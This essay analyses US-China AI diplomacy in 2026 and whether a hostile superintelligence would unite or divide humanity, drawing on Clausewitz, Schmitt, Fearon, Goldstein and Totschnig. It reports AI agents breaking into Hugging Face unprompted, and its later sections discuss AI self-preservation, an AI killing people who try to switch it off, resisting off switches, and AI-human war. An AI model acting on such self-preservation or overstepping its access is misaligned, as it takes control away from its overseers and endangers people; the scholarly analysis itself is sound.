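Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that their armed forces should not begin any major operation without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. But the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.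 relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping AI under human control, but the account does not mention armed forces.

Trump made a broader announcement on the day of Bessent's interview. He told reporters that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not explain what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Even so, this was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

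The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the delegations met as planned or what they produced.

### Chips and the race

The United States has repeatedly tightened its controls on advanced chips at about the time it agreed with China on an AI issue. It did so two weeks before the Bletchley meeting and two weeks after the Lima meeting. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using data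 centres abroad to access chips that they cannot buy at home. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

The new controls could hurt China a good deal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres overseas, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. On 1 December it also complained about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, and accused Washington of trying to suppress China's AI development (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*).

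Trump has also loosened some controls. He allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, then suggested in November that it might sell China its better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. Supporters and opponents of these sales mostly argue about which policy keeps America ahead. A government that thought the chips might soon help to build an enemy of all humankind would presumably worry more about how anyone used them than about who bought them.

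Some American politicians openly describe AI as a race with China. In mid-September Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing safety rules into law would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. On 20 November, at the press conference where he announced joint guardrails, Trump said again that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese professor, told the newspaper he thought the United States wanted to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks to CNBC support that reading. He said American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous"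 Chinese models.

### Whom would a slowdown favour?

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI. But he also wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", because this would give them room to slow down. The argument makes sense for the country in the lead, which could spend six months on safety tests and still finish first if it were a year ahead.

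China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told CBS News that Beijing views calls to slow down as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

Both governments have reason to be wary of slowing down. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead. If it alone loses six months to safety work, its lead shrinks to six months, which is what Johnson fears. If both countries slow down equally, the lead stays at twelve months, and China has agreed to remain second for as long as the slowdown lasts. If the United States also cuts off China's supply of chips, the lead may even grow. Stalin faced a similar offer in 1946, when the United States, which already had the atomic bomb, proposed that he stop work on his own.

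Under Amodei's plan, the better the chip controls work, the more time American companies have to be careful, but the less reason China has to join them. China might accept a slowdown if it received something in return, such as chips or a guaranteed share of the benefits, or if it feared losing control of AI more than coming second. Its refusal suggests that it either doesn't fear losing control that much, despite Xi's warnings, or doubts that the Americans would slow down. Xi has asked for human control of AI, which is compatible with developing it as fast as possible.

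Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks a coordinated slowdown may be the wrong proposal to make to China. She would start with easier matters, such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity and keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. This approach requires neither trust nor inspectors. But two countries that each make their own systems safer may still rush for fear of losing, and rushing is a large part of the danger.

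### Fear or trade?

Cooperation between the two governments did not quite increase along with the warnings about AI, which suggests that fear of AI was not the main reason for these agreements.

| Period | Warnings about AI | Relations between the two countries | Joint steps on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Growing | Recovering from a low point in early 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, Geneva talks, nuclear statement |
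| 2025 | Growing | Trade war, then a truce | No major agreement |
| 2026 | Growing quickly, with serious incidents from July | Improving | Dialogue, incident channel, understanding on military AI (as Bessent tells it) |

Three periods can't prove much, but the joint steps followed the state of relations more closely than the warnings. The timing also makes it harder to credit the summer's AI break-ins for the 2026 talks. By China's account, the presidents had agreed in May to hold talks, two months before the first break-in.

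Trade diplomacy could explain much of the cooperation on AI. The two chief trade negotiators chaired the AI talks, which came with a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the AI measures among these other results of the year's summits. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* presents Xi's unusual hospitality in Shenzhen as a way to stop further American chip controls. A promise to cooperate on AI safety may have served the same purpose, and he gave up very little by making it.

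The armed forces were talking more too. In November American and Chinese officials met in Washington to discuss communication in a crisis, and in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China, though it still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). The two countries were making agreements about ships, soybeans and tariffs at the same time, so an agreement about AI does not need a special explanation.

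Better relations can explain why the two governments were ready to sign an agreement, but not why they chose AI as its subject. Relations were friendlier in the early 2010s, but the governments didn't set up an AI hotline then. Shortly before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda.

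Trump's change of mind about guardrails is the best single piece of evidence for the effect of fear. He changed his mind as technology outages were growing in the United States and after he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of them, although it is unclear how much AI was to blame. His party had also just lost the midterm elections, so he may have been responding to frightened voters rather than to any fear of his own. That would still be an effect of the danger, because public pressure can make a government respond to a threat.

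Cooperation probably depends on both fear and good relations, and good relations are easier to lose. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended talks with the United States on climate change and cancelled several military meetings. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to the island. China knew that climate change and nuclear war threaten both countries, but it suspended the talks to put pressure on Washington.

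### What the agreements prevent

So far the agreements prevent almost nothing. They do not require any company to delay a model, either army to give up a weapon, or either government to allow inspections.

The understanding on military AI comes closest to a restraint, if China shares Bessent's version of it. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what would count as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or someone would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

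A rule like this could help prevent a war started by a software error. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because it covers only the decisions that people hand over to machines, and a superintelligence seeking power would try to take it without their permission.

The incident channel may prove more useful. If a model from California did shut down hospitals in Shanghai, American officials could warn Beijing before it started looking for a culprit. Beijing would have more reason to believe them if they had already reported several smaller accidents honestly, so the governments need to practice using the channel before a crisis. As of mid-November, they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

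Both sides also have to want to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that sharing test methods could help the two governments agree on where to stop, something neither of the other measures does. But a government that explains its tests in detail may also reveal what its best models can do, so the exchange will probably begin with methods that reveal little about those models.

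### What each side of the argument can claim

Believers in the uniting effect can fairly say that the danger has put AI on the agenda of two governments that are in a dispute over the chips it runs on. Both presidents now say publicly that AI could become hard to control, and one has gone from resisting guardrails to promising them. Cold War arms control also began modestly, but only after the Cuban missile crisis. No AI incident has yet frightened Washington and Beijing as much as that crisis frightened Washington and Moscow.

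A sceptic can answer that neither country has given up anything it wanted. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, China still refuses to slow down, and both are trying to win. I think the sceptic has the stronger case on unity, because almost any two rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents. The sceptic goes too far only in saying that the danger has had no effect.

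Better evidence may come soon. If the trade truce lapses on 10 January 2027 and the two governments still warn each other about AI incidents, trade will no longer explain why they talk. But if China closes the channel to protest against chip controls, as it broke off climate talks over Taiwan, people who think the AI threat unites countries will lose their best example so far.

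## What would people still fight each other over?

Even if Washington and Beijing keep warning each other about AI incidents, most wars are between other people. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026), a widely used record of armed conflict, counted 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. These eight included the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel. Thirteen of the 65 killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the programme's threshold for a war. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people that year.

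The programme counts a conflict of this sort only if the two sides disagree about who should govern or who should hold some territory, and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. The 65 cases are therefore a rough list of the claims to land and power that people were willing to kill for. In 57 of them, a government was fighting an armed group rather than another state.

These figures show that several years of warnings about AI did not stop people from fighting, but they can't show how an actual attack by a machine would affect the fighting. A commander in Sudan had no reason to worry more about a superintelligence that did not exist than about the militia in the next town. The figures also end seven months before the AI break-ins of July 2026, and they can't include wars that people decided not to start.

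Other researchers get different totals. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, used the same programme's data but put the year's deaths at more than 255,000. According to CPNN's *UAB School for a Culture of Peace annual report*, a Barcelona institute counted only 40 armed conflicts in 2025. Anyone who wants to show that fear of AI has reduced war will have to use the same count throughout.

### Land, energy and minerals

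A machine enemy would probably postpone most quarrels over land, because both sides would need their soldiers elsewhere. But a truce leaves each side with the land it holds that day. A truce along the front lines of 2025 would have left Russia with about a fifth of Ukraine. If other governments asked Ukrainians to accept this for the sake of humankind, they could reasonably ask why Russia should not withdraw for the same reason.

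Governments that expect a truce also have a reason to seize land before it begins. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August 1945, a week before the emperor announced Japan's surrender. Soviet troops landed in the Kuril Islands after the announcement and had occupied the whole chain by early September. Japan still claims the southernmost islands, and the two countries have never signed a peace treaty.

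The threat would worsen quarrels over energy and minerals, at least for a time, because everyone would need more of both at once to build weapons and run defensive computers. In early 1944, while their armies were preparing to land in Normandy, Churchill and Roosevelt exchanged suspicious telegrams about Middle Eastern oil. Each had heard that the other wanted to take his country's share. They settled the matter by negotiation, as might be expected of close allies with a war to win.

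The United States and China would find this harder. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in missiles, electric motors and the machines that make chips. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of these metals. It suspended the rule a month later as part of a trade truce. In a war against a machine, a country that controlled such a supply could demand a great deal for it.

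### Whose machine defends everyone?

The best defence against a hostile AI might be another AI that people can still control. If so, allies would compete harder to control that system, because whoever did could later turn it on the others. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's.

Even close allies have quarrelled over a weapon they developed together. In Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. They also promised never to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. Three years later Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with any country, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the agreement. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, partly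 because it did not want to depend on the Americans.

Allies can share control of a finished weapon. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted American nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. A defensive AI could have a similar lock, but two officers may be too slow if the attack takes seconds. The lock also wouldn't stop an ally from copying the software. An ally that had seen how the system worked could build another without the lock, and the others would know this from the start.

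### Command and losses

Extreme danger can settle an argument between allies about command. Britain and France fought Germany for more than three and a half years under separate commanders, because neither government wanted a foreigner to decide where its soldiers died. On 21 March 1918, a German offensive began driving their armies apart. Five days later, the two governments gave the French general Ferdinand Foch the job of coordinating both armies. The American commander, John Pershing, still refused to break up his army to fill gaps in theirs, though he lent them some units during the emergency.

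Losses cause longer-lasting resentment. From 1941 Stalin pressed Britain and the United States to land in France and draw German troops away from the Soviet Union, but they did not do so until June 1944. He suspected them of letting the Germans and the Russians wear each other out. By the end of the war about 27 million Soviet citizens had died, compared with fewer than half a million each from Britain and the United States. Soviet leaders cited those deaths for decades as a reason they deserved a say over Eastern Europe. The students in Munich who turned on their allies after unequal contributions acted on the same grievance on a much smaller scale.

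A war against an AI would raise new questions of this kind. If the AI was running in data centres around the world, the allies might have to shut them all down, and the countries with the most data centres would lose the most. An American president would want to be sure that China had shut down its own. The allies would accept a common command more easily while defeat looked likely, but the danger would also make them argue more fiercely over who had sacrificed the most for the victory.

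### Who rules afterwards?

While the outcome of a war is uncertain, allies have a good reason to put off deciding who will rule afterward. But they don't always wait, even during an emergency. Stalin was already arranging Poland's next government in 1944, while the war was still being fought. Once victory looks likely, the quarrel becomes sharper than before, because the allies then have large armies and must divide a great deal of damaged territory.

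The same question would arise inside countries. A government fighting a machine would need wide powers over its citizens' computers, communications and electricity, and might be slow to give them up. A harmless example from a stable democracy is Britain's wartime identity cards, introduced in September 1939 and kept until 1952. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AI as capable as people concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. This scenario does not require a hostile machine. If whoever commanded the defences also owned most of the economy, citizens would have little to bargain with, and some might decide to fight while they still could.

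### Would abundance end these quarrels?

Some writers expect the reverse, because AI might make people so rich that hardly anything is worth a war. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler makes this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). When two sides divide a fixed amount, one can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong reason to grab most of it. Drexler thinks that reason would weaken if AI increased the total a thousandfold.

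He measures the value of wealth on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling adds the same value. A state that has half of today's resources and keeps a half share after the thousandfold increase would gain 6.9 units on this scale. Taking 90 per cent instead would add only another 0.6.

This affects how much risk a greedy state should accept. Suppose that fighting would win it 90 per cent of the wealth, unless the war destroyed the new wealth and left the state with what it has today. On that scale, with growth of 50 per cent, it should fight unless the chance of this is above 59 per cent. With thousandfold growth, a chance of 8 per cent is enough to deter it. So abundance could discourage war much as a machine enemy could, by giving both sides more to lose.

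Drexler acknowledges a weakness of the scale in a note. Raising a share from 50 to 90 per cent adds the same 0.6 units however large the total is, so by this measure the temptation never shrinks. He replies that most people would care far more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a fortune they had not yet received. He also says that his argument depends on leaders facing, in effect, one big decision about the whole increase. But governments would probably get the new wealth year by year, and in any one year the dispute over shares might look much as it does now.

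William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Rendall and colleagues cite them, along with Drexler, for the idea that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict. But in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn of new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and races to grab resources in space that faster growth would bring within reach.

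The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026) that AI cannot end scarcity, because the supply of some goods, such as untouched nature, city housing, attractive jobs and high status, is hard or impossible to increase. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in 1976, because getting them usually depends on being ahead of others in something else, such as money. Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) explains why Hirsch expected economic growth to revive quarrels over who gets what. Once people have enough food and clothing, they want things that growth cannot supply to everyone. They need not be vain or envious to want a stretch of coast, which is pleasant in itself but limited in supply.

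*AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that knowledge, design and analysis will become much cheaper, while land, energy, other physical resources and human time remain limited. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), physical space on Earth will probably become more valuable as the things people can reproduce become cheaper. Abundance might therefore make some disputes over land worse.

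A war in South America shows the difference between goods that people can learn to make more of and goods they can't. In 1879 Chile went to war with Bolivia and Peru over a desert rich in nitrates, which were used in fertiliser and explosives. Chile won and took Bolivia's whole coast. Early in the twentieth century German chemists learned to make the same compounds from nitrogen in the air, and the nitrate trade later collapsed. Nobody would now fight a war for Chilean nitrates. But Bolivia still has a navy and still wants access to the sea. It took Chile to the International Court of Justice over this in 2013 and lost in 2018.

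Tyssedal's argument does not prove that war will continue, even if scarcity does. Bolivia went to court instead of going to war, and people in London compete fiercely for houses without violence. Competition for scarce things leads to war mainly where neither side trusts a court, a market or a neighbour's promise to settle it.

Security is harder to share than a coastline. If one state gets 900 of the 1,000 units and its rival gets 100, both are far richer than today, but the first can afford an army nine times as large. The rival may therefore be in more danger than before. Drexler concedes that people's desire for power over others remains a problem, but he thinks states could build defences strong enough that one side's greater wealth would not threaten the other. Whether this is possible depends on weapons that nobody has invented yet. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might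 let states make promises they could not break. This would directly address the commitment problem, though a state could use the same ability to make threats it could not take back.

Rank is the one good discussed here that no invention can make more plentiful. Only one country can be the most powerful, and if the United States and China both want that for its own sake, making each of them a thousand times richer will not satisfy both.

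AI would also bring people abundance only if it stayed under their control, in which case it would not be their common enemy. Survivors of a war against a superintelligence might be too frightened to build another one, and would then have to divide what was left of a much poorer world.

### Fighting in the name of humanity

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, distrusted anyone who claimed to fight for humankind. In *The Concept of the Political*, a 1927 essay that he expanded in 1932, he argued that politics rests on the distinction between friends and enemies. By an enemy he meant a group that one's own group might have to fight, not a business competitor or someone a person dislikes. Disputes about religion, money or morals can all become political in this sense if they divide people deeply enough. If Schmitt was right, ending scarcity would remove one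 reason for war, but people could still fight over others, such as religion or morals.

Carl Schmitt wrote that humanity cannot wage war because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". An enemy is still a human being, so no group of people can be the enemy of all humanity. A state that claims to fight for humanity is therefore using a word that belongs to everybody against one opponent. Schmitt thought this made wars crueller, because it turns the opponent into an outlaw who has no right to be treated as human. He had probably noticed an example in his youth, when Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany in April 1917 and called the German submarine campaign "a warfare against mankind".

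A hostile superintelligence would make Schmitt's first premise false, since it would be on this planet and would not be human. Schmitt's enemy need not be hateful, so it would not matter if the machine acted without malice, as Bostrom argued it might. If the machine could fight back and people had to fight it to survive, it would be close enough to an enemy that Schmitt's claim about humanity would no longer hold.

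His suspicion of those who speak for humanity would still apply. In a war against a machine, people would still argue about which humans were on humanity's side. The coalition would have to decide what to do about a government that had accepted the AI's offer, a company that refused to shut down its servers, and a country that wanted to stay neutral. It would be easy to call them enemies of humankind, and in some cases true. But a government could use the same phrase against a rival that had only turned away foreign inspectors. The temptation to do so is greatest before a superintelligence exists, when there are only people to accuse.

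Schmitt went too far in suggesting that claims to act for humankind are always a trick. The doctors who eradicated smallpox said they were working for all humankind, and they didn't use that claim to justify conquest. Such a claim can also be correct when it serves a state's interests. If a state bombed a foreign data centre that really was about to release a superintelligence, it would protect everyone, including the people it bombed. One practical test is whether the state accepts the rules it imposes on others. The Soviet government could reasonably complain that Baruch's plan failed this test while the Americans kept their bombs.

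### Unity by conquest

Schmitt also asked who would hold the enormous power of a world united by its economy and technology. It might be the state that led the fight against the AI. Humankind would then be united, but only because one government had used the emergency to bring the others under its control.

The Greek alliance against Persia turned into an Athenian empire. In 478 BC, after a Persian invasion failed, Athens and many smaller cities formed a league to continue the war. Members could provide ships or money. Most preferred to pay, and Athens spent the money on its own fleet. When the island of Naxos tried to leave around 470, Athens besieged it and forced it to stay. In 454 the Athenians moved the league's treasury to their own city, and they kept collecting payments after the fighting with Persia ended. The historian Thucydides blamed the allies for their own weakness, because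 they had avoided military service by paying for a navy that could defeat them. Governments that left the defence against an AI to the strongest among them would be making the same mistake.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a gentler kind of American leadership in 2024. In his plan, the United States would race ahead, use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate an international safety system from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. China would have to let the United States get that far without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing more damage than Americans were willing to accept. The United States would also have to care about safety once it had won. And an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United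 States itself.

If one state did gain a decisive advantage, wars between states might well end, and in that narrow sense the common-enemy argument would be right. But the peace would depend on the ruler staying strong. Rebels brought down the Qin dynasty within fifteen years of its victory over the other Chinese kingdoms. A ruler with a superintelligence to watch every citizen might never face a successful revolt, which would make the peace more durable but leave people with no way to correct a bad government. States that expected this outcome would have a strong reason to fight before a rival gained the advantage.

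A powerful state can lead an alliance without behaving like Athens. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command and told American troops to leave the country. The United States complained but withdrew them. An alliance against superintelligence might find it harder to be so tolerant. France could not endanger its allies much by leaving the command, but a country that left an alliance against AI might build a superintelligence itself. Even a well-meaning leader would then have a serious argument for forcing that country back into the alliance, as Athens did with Naxos.

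## Would the nature of war change?

Most of the disputes that could persist despite a common enemy, such as those over who holds land or who rules after a victory, are political in Clausewitz's sense. If people kept fighting over them, only the weapons of war would change. The nature of war would change only if AI took over something more basic, such as the choice of what to fight for.

*Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2023) distinguishes wars in which a state uses a superintelligence from wars that a superintelligence wages on its own behalf. Two superintelligences might also fight each other. Clausewitz defined war as force used to make an enemy do one's will, and he described three forces that shape it, which are hostility, chance and policy. His account fits some of these conflicts better than others.

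### People against people, with AI on both sides

Colin Gray, a British-American scholar of strategy, held that war cannot change its nature. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, quotes his remark that only "some confused theorists" believe otherwise. Antulio Echevarria, an American historian of military thought, wrote in 2003 about globalisation and new military technology. He accepted that the nature of war was changing, but still found Clausewitz's framework more useful than any alternative. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Clausewitz expected the relative strength of his three forces to vary from war to war while the forces themselves stayed the same.

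Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, extended this view to AI. He regards AI as a tool, and earlier tools such as landmines also act without a human decision. AI also carries human biases, because people design it and describe the problem it has to solve. Above all, people still choose whether to fight and what for. A general could use AI as chess players use computers. In 2005, two amateurs with chess programs won a tournament against grandmasters who also had programs, because the amateurs were better at working with them.

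He says the argument holds as long as humans remain in control. He was fairly confident that they would, partly because computers do what people tell them. That was easier to believe in 2022 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. Human biases would not keep a machine loyal either, just as Roman service did not keep Arminius loyal. He learned to fight as an officer in that service and destroyed three Roman legions in AD 9.

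Military opinion is divided on whether the nature of war would change. Wing Commander Alison Morton of the Royal Air Force expects war to remain a human activity directed by politics, as violent and as subject to chance as before. Ifri, a French research institute, warned in September 2026 that people risk losing control over entire aspects of military operations. It treated the effect on war's nature as a separate question.

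### Could calculation replace battle?

Compagnoni thinks Alloui-Cros is probably right about existing AI, but his own article is about a conscious AI far more intelligent than people, which he thinks could make chance or policy almost irrelevant.

Compagnoni first considers violence. Clausewitz asked whether two sides could compare their strength by calculation instead of fighting, a "war by algebra", and decided that people were too passionate for it. Two AI commanders might not be so passionate, and Compagnoni imagines them working out who would win and then each destroying its own forces accordingly. The arrangement would fail if a human commander overruled the machine, or if one side's leaders were human and fought on against the odds.

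The commanders would have no clear reason to destroy anything. If they agree on who would win, they can give that side what it would have won and keep the tanks, as in Fearon's theory. Agreeing on the odds also doesn't guarantee peace. The two states in the oilfield example knew their odds exactly, and the declining one still attacked because it could not trust its rival's promises. Better calculation could prevent wars caused by miscalculation, but not those caused by mistrust. Each government would also have a reason to supply false figures for the calculation.

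Alloui-Cros worried that war might become permanent if it were reduced to painless calculation. Both men cite a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation and kill only the citizens the computer lists as casualties. The war has lasted 500 years because it is so tidy that no one wants to stop it. It is still a war by Clausewitz's definition, because each planet kills people for a political purpose.

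Compagnoni's argument about chance depends on how much a machine could know. Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that makes war harder in practice than on paper, including exhaustion, fear, poor information and bad luck. Compagnoni compares a superintelligence to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows where everything is and how it is moving, and can therefore calculate the future. A commander with that knowledge would face almost no friction.

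He concedes that perfect knowledge is impossible, because in many systems small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. A superintelligence might predict the course of a one-hour air raid almost exactly and still have little idea how a two-year war would end.

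A clever enemy would also bring chance back on purpose. The best poker programs make some of their choices at random, because a player who always bluffs with the same cards is easy to beat. Two superintelligent commanders would have the same reason to be unpredictable. A machine could therefore remove most of the chance from a war only if the other side had no comparable machine.

His argument about policy is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a conscious machine or perfect knowledge. Suppose two governments each have a superintelligent AI with no will of its own. Each government knows that the other's AI will attack without pause, so it has to let its own AI respond without pause, and the fighting soon moves too fast for any minister to follow. Governments can program limits in advance, but they have less control once the war has begun.

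Something similar has happened with human armies. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise a new plan for a million men. The Kaiser's hope proved false that night, but a railway timetable had already limited his government's choices. The First World War was still a war, because each government wanted something from it, and in 1918 a new German government ended it by asking for terms.

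If nobody could call the machines off, a government would lose even that power. Neither side could take back its decision, which would be a real break with the wars Clausewitz described. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November would help prevent this if both armies kept to it. Hostility is less likely to change. Compagnoni suspects that this passion may be the only one of the three forces to survive unchanged.

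### People against a superintelligence

Compagnoni thinks an AI can wage war only if it has freely chosen a purpose, which he links to consciousness. If it kills people without such a purpose, he calls the result an "unnatural disaster" instead of a war.

Some harm done by AI would be an accident rather than an act of war. If a faulty air defence system started shooting down airliners, engineers would look for the fault, and nobody would try to negotiate with it. But an AI could have a purpose without being conscious. A chess program has one in every practical sense, since it plans ahead and changes its plan when its opponent finds a good move. Clausewitz was writing mainly about states, which are not conscious either. Nor would an AI need to have chosen its purpose, since most soldiers have no choice about the purpose of the war they fight in. An AI that seized power stations to keep itself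 running, and killed anyone who tried to switch it off, would be using force to make people leave it alone, whether or not it felt anything.

An AI would not have to hate anyone to wage war, because hostile intentions would be enough. Compagnoni notes that Clausewitz distinguished these intentions, without which there is no war, from hostile feelings, which can be strong or weak. Compagnoni speculates that a conscious AI might come to value itself so highly that it feared every human activity, which would give it something like passion. The people involved would also bring plenty of feeling to the war.

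His doubt about whether people and a superintelligence could understand each other is harder to answer. People don't wage war on cats or apes, he says, and a superintelligence might not wage war on people either. It might not recognise the same acts as violent. If people could not tell what it wanted, they could not give in to it, so it could use force to remove them but not to make them comply.

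### Could people and an AI make a deal?

A war can be an instrument of policy only if each side could in principle get what it wants by other means. If people could offer an AI something it wanted, or threaten something it valued, fighting the AI would be a way of bargaining, as war is between states.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to this case. He considers AIs that have goals that conflict with human ones, can plan around others' decisions, and are about as powerful as humankind. They need not be conscious or have a government, and they could fight inside existing countries, like rebels in a civil war. Like states, both sides should prefer a settlement to a war, but Goldstein thinks there is a significant chance they would fail to reach one.

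Humans and an AI might disagree about who would win. Nobody has fought such a war, test scores are weak evidence of an AI's ability to fight, and biological weapons may do nothing to a computer. Many people may also refuse to believe that a machine could beat them. In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If it destroys a fifth, humans who feel certain of victory will demand at least 80 per cent in any settlement. An AI that puts its chances at one in two will demand at least 40 per cent, so no deal can satisfy both.

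People would also expect any AI they made peace with to grow stronger and come back with larger demands. The issues they would have to negotiate make this worse, because accepting an off switch would weaken the AI from then on, while winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right would shift some power to the AI. But he cites Fearon's argument that rivals can often keep the peace if power shifts gradually. That gives people a reason to prevent sudden jumps in what AI can do, even if they cannot stop its progress.

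If war came, it might be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these figures, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

States often limit wars by observing obvious lines, such as a coast, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. The United States and China fought each other in Korea but did not invade each other's territory. Such lines work best when both sides have the same kind of thing to lose. An AI might have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres might be in the middle of human cities.

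Goldstein suggests creating the missing lines. Borrowing a 1955 idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, he imagines a published list that matches each human city to a group of the AI's computers. Threatening those computers would not deter an AI that had copied itself somewhere else. People might also give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. But Goldstein also wants to limit how fast AIs improve, and that would be hard to enforce on a continent they governed.

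Wolfhart Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that people and an AI could each gain the power to destroy the other, and that the AI might attack because it saw people as a threat to its existence. Trying to keep the AI under control could then cause the catastrophe that control was meant to prevent.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a trap similar to the trust dilemma between racing states. People can trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

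*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reports Totschnig's recommendation that people surrender first, provided that the AI is reasonably likely to want cooperation. He thinks both sides would gain more from cooperating than from dominating. The paper objects that his model gives each side only one move, either attack or surrender. In practice, people could show that they were willing to cooperate while they were still developing the AI.

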